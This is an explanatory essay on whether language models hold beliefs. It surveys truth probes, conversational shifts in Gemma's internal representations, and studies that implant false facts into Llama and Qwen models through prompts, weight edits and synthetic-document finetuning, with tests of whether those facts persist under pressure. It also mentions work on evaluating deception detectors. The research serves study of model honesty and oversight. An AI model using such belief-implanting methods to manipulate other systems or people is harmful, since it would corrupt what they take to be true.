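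Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check this against several theories of belief. The characters act on their memories in ways that serve their goals, which is enough for belief on Stalnaker's and Dennett's theories. Eric Schwitzgebel also requires a disposition to have certain conscious experiences. On his theory, anything with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline case, so the characters are borderline cases if they have no conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs.

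A sentence in a character's file is much like the chess computer's record of the rook. If someone changed "The party starts at five" to "The party starts at seven", we would expect the character to arrive two hours late, because the sentence guides its plans as a description of how things are. But a sentence that the program never retrieves affects the character no more than the encyclopaedia affected the sheik.

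However, the file contains only what has happened in Smallville. It doesn't need to include the facts that guests want to know when a party starts or that people sleep at night. The character relies on such facts whenever it makes a plan, and they come from the model's weights. So even if we accept the file as a set of beliefs, we still have to decide whether the weights contain beliefs.

### Four conditions for belief

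Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model may keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it to predict text. Some people think a model cannot know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the purpose of training with the way a model achieves it. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had more descendants but still produced people who keep track of the truth about many things.

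We can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if one of them is true or a dollar if the other is, and seeing which bet she chooses. This does not work with a model, which cannot receive a dollar and may not want one. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four conditions for counting it as belief:

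- **Accuracy.** On questions that the model should be able to answer, the state marks mostly truths as true.
- **Coherence.** It gives a sentence and its negation opposite marks, and gives the same mark to different ways of saying the same thing. It also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author."
- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject. A state would fail this condition if it marked truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in the opposite way.
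- **Use.** The model relies on the state in deciding what to write. Suppose it advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. If researchers alter the state so that it marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the advice should get worse.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on suitable questions, which leaves room for false beliefs. In the same way, someone learning an unknown language starts with remarks about rain and chairs, not monetary policy. Once we have used truths to find the state, we can look for falsehoods that it marks as true. The spectators of the chess game likewise relied on nine correct positions to make sense of the tenth.

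Uniformity is harder to justify as a condition for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because we could do little with a state that we had to find again for every subject. They accept that a model that tracked the truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense. Failing this condition is therefore better evidence that any beliefs a model has are hard to measure than that it has none.

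### Reading truth from inside a model

To look for such a state, researchers use probes, small programs like the one that reconstructed a map from a model's activity in the grid experiment. A common kind multiplies each number in one of the model's lists by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*, and P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the numbers the model computes for a sentence. The researchers fit *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* to sentences they already know to be true or false, then test the probe on new sentences.

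In 2023 the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that probes of this type were very accurate, but the sentences they used contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

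An invented model with only two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose *h*₁ is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, while *h*₂ is 1 if the main words usually go together and −1 if they don't. A probe that ignores *h*₁ and multiplies *h*₂ by 3 gives these results:

| Sentence | *h*₁ (truth) | *h*₂ (association) | Probe's P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
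| Penguins can fly. | −1 | −1 | 0.05 |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | −1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Penguins cannot fly. | 1 | −1 | 0.05 |

The probe is right about the sentences without "not" and wrong about the others. If the researchers had tested only the sentences about Paris being the capital and penguins flying, they would have thought that the probe detected truth. Other properties, such as being both true and easy to check online, are harder to separate from truth than the one this probe tracks.

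Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a state that gives each sentence and its negation opposite values, without relying on sentences already known to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many states would pass this test, such as one that marks whether most Westerners believe a sentence. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the method, it also failed on rephrased sentences.

More recent probes handle logic better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements about topics including animal classes, chemical element symbols and Spanish translations. The probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on those three topics they did noticeably better with "and". One possible reason is that the model processes "or" less reliably. Another is that the probes were measuring something like the average truth of the two halves. Such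 a probe would give "A and B" and "A or B" the same score when only A is true, so it would misclassify one of them.

An accurate probe shows that a researcher can extract the truth of a statement from a model's activity, but not that the model uses this information. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested for use by asking a model whether a statement was true, altering the activity that seemed to represent the statement's truth, and checking how the model's answer changed. Without a test of this kind, an accurate probe is evidence of something closer to storage than to belief.

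### When the answers change with the conversation

Beliefs are also supposed to be fairly stable, but what a model says can depend heavily on its prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that when a model contradicts what it said in another conversation, we may not know whether it is saying something it believes is false, is playing a role, or has changed its mind. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so an apparent lie is better understood as an honest answer. They recommend varying the prompt to see how the model's behaviour changes, but they acknowledge that there may be no definite fact about what current models believe.

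*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives some idea of how large these changes can be. The 2026 study *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* put questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B with nothing before them, on "opposite day", and after conversations about consciousness or about chakras, the centres of energy that some Indian traditions locate in the body. The model answered these percentages of questions correctly:

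| Questions about | Nothing before | Opposite day | After talk of consciousness | After talk of chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not given | Not given | 0% |

The conversations mainly changed the model's answers on the subject being discussed and hardly affected its answers about general facts. The model's internal activity also changed. Before the conversation about consciousness, a measure of this activity scored factual answers to questions on that subject above non-factual ones, but afterward it scored them below. This happened even when the researchers had also fitted the measure to opposite day, which should have kept it from just following the answer the model was about to give.

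The conversation may have changed the model's beliefs, or the model may have begun to represent truth in the opposite way, which would make the measure incorrect. We can infer that one of these changed only if we assume that the other stayed the same. Similarly, we could infer what the man under the tree wanted from his behaviour only if we already knew what he believed.

There is some evidence that models can distinguish what is true from what a character would accept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) considers false claims that people of a past era believed. One probe separated these from claims that were also false by the era's standards. It read almost entirely different activity from the probe for truth. The truth probe was trained on plain statements, but it still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and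 99% in Qwen 3 8B, so the change of format probably did not distort its results much. However, the study warns that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a claim is, and claims that whole societies once believed usually sound plausible.

An actor who plays a doctor does not believe he is one, and we can tell because he would not try to treat someone in the audience who fell ill. We can test a model in a similar way by starting a new conversation. Gemma then answers most of the questions about chakras correctly again, because its weights have not changed. One could say that the model never lost its beliefs, or that it had different ones during the earlier conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, so they allow for such short-lived beliefs. Either way, the model's answers do not shift enough for us to simply conclude that it has no beliefs,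 since its accuracy on general facts fell by only four percentage points.

### Implanting false facts

By entering the rook on the wrong square, the operator showed us what the computer would do with a false record. Researchers can now put false information into language models on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training ended, so nothing it had learned contradicted them. Others were false versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors, or absurdities, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

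The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in a language model. The first was to put the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second was to change the model's weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit, which replaces one answer with another. The third, called synthetic document finetuning, was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

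One of the false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would use it, Slocum and colleagues asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Models that had the false facts in their prompt and models trained on the documents both used them widely, except for some of the absurd ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce this effect. The false facts could also affect answers to distantly related questions. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

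This is a good test of whether a model uses the information, because a model that could only repeat a sentence about cakes would not write the right oven code. It also comes close to the integration with other beliefs that Stich required. But a model could do all of this by acting as if the prompt were true, without believing it. A model whose prompt gives 450°F may still have 350°F in its weights, whereas the chess computer had only one record of the position.

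Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether the models would give up the false facts under pressure. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". They showed the models a text containing the false fact and asked what was wrong with it. They had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models with the fact only in their prompt often gave it up, while those trained on the documents usually defended it, except for some of the absurd facts. More time to reason made little difference. A version of Qwen3-32B with the false fact about cakes noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

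Defending a claim suggests belief more strongly than using it does, but the results were not always consistent. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false in someone else's text. People can also rely, without noticing, on something they would reject if asked. But if a model accepts a law in one task and denies it in the next, the best answer to whether it believes the law may be a list of the tasks in which it accepts the law and those in which it denies it.

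The probes gave a different ranking. An ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 true and false answers to general questions, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most absurd claims. This happened whether the claims were implanted through training documents or prompts, even though the prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. So a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model holds it only weakly.

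In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to find any difference between the true facts and the false ones. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false facts. They missed only facts implanted with documents about events after the model's original training, and three of the five about earlier events.

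Slocum and colleagues stress that such a difference need not mean the model disbelieves the fact. Invented documents contain more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe may pick up on that. One probe responded partly to activity associated with hypothetical scenarios. This could mean that the model held some implanted facts as suppositions, as a chess program holds a position it is only trying out, but the evidence is too slight to tell.

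### A model that accepts whatever it reads

Making a model believe a fact by training it on documents requires a new round of training for each fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the relevant fact, and then tested the model on facts that were not in its training data.

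In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the prompt states that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model then has to plan a visit to Canada's capital, taking the altitude into account, or estimate the city's altitude. Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000.

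The requirement not to mention the prompt makes a large difference. In a smaller test, the original model relied on the fact in 30% of its responses, but in only 8% did it rely on the fact without citing the prompt. Citing the prompt is a reasonable sign that a model is following instructions, but an imperfect sign that it disbelieves the fact. Someone who has just read about an election result may say where she read it and still believe it. The trained model tended to attribute events after its original training to the prompt, so the requirement may partly explain why it did worse with them.

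The trained model was also easier to talk out of its claims than models trained on documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, which made it cite the prompt less often and maintain its claims longer when challenged. They warn that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how strongly it believed the fact.

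Because of this, they also looked inside the model with a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words that this activity makes more likely later on. They measured how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while a model was producing a claim. The original model would not usually make the claim itself, so they gave it the trained model's text to read. In the original model, these words appeared far more often with a false fact than without one. In the trained model, a false fact in the marked part of the prompt produced no more of these words than a true one.

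This is evidence that the trained model does not privately reject what it says, but weaker evidence that the model believes it. A reader absorbed in a novel does not keep thinking that the story is false either, and the model had learned to continue documents in which nobody questioned the fact. Its training had in effect made it like the chess computer, which accepts any square the operator touches.

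Accepting one false claim should not make a believer worse at telling what is real in general. Sutradhar and Roger checked this by asking models whether things such as Hogwarts or an invented river were real or fictional. Their model kept most of its original ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones, whereas models trained on documents about a single fact lost much of it. The most robust implanted claims may therefore hold up partly because the model has become worse at making this distinction in general.

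Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes what it is told about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. Putting such facts in the marked part of the prompt had no clear advantage over an ordinary prompt. The small models they used often acted as if they believed ordinary prompts too, and the researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether the models believed what they read or were going along with it.
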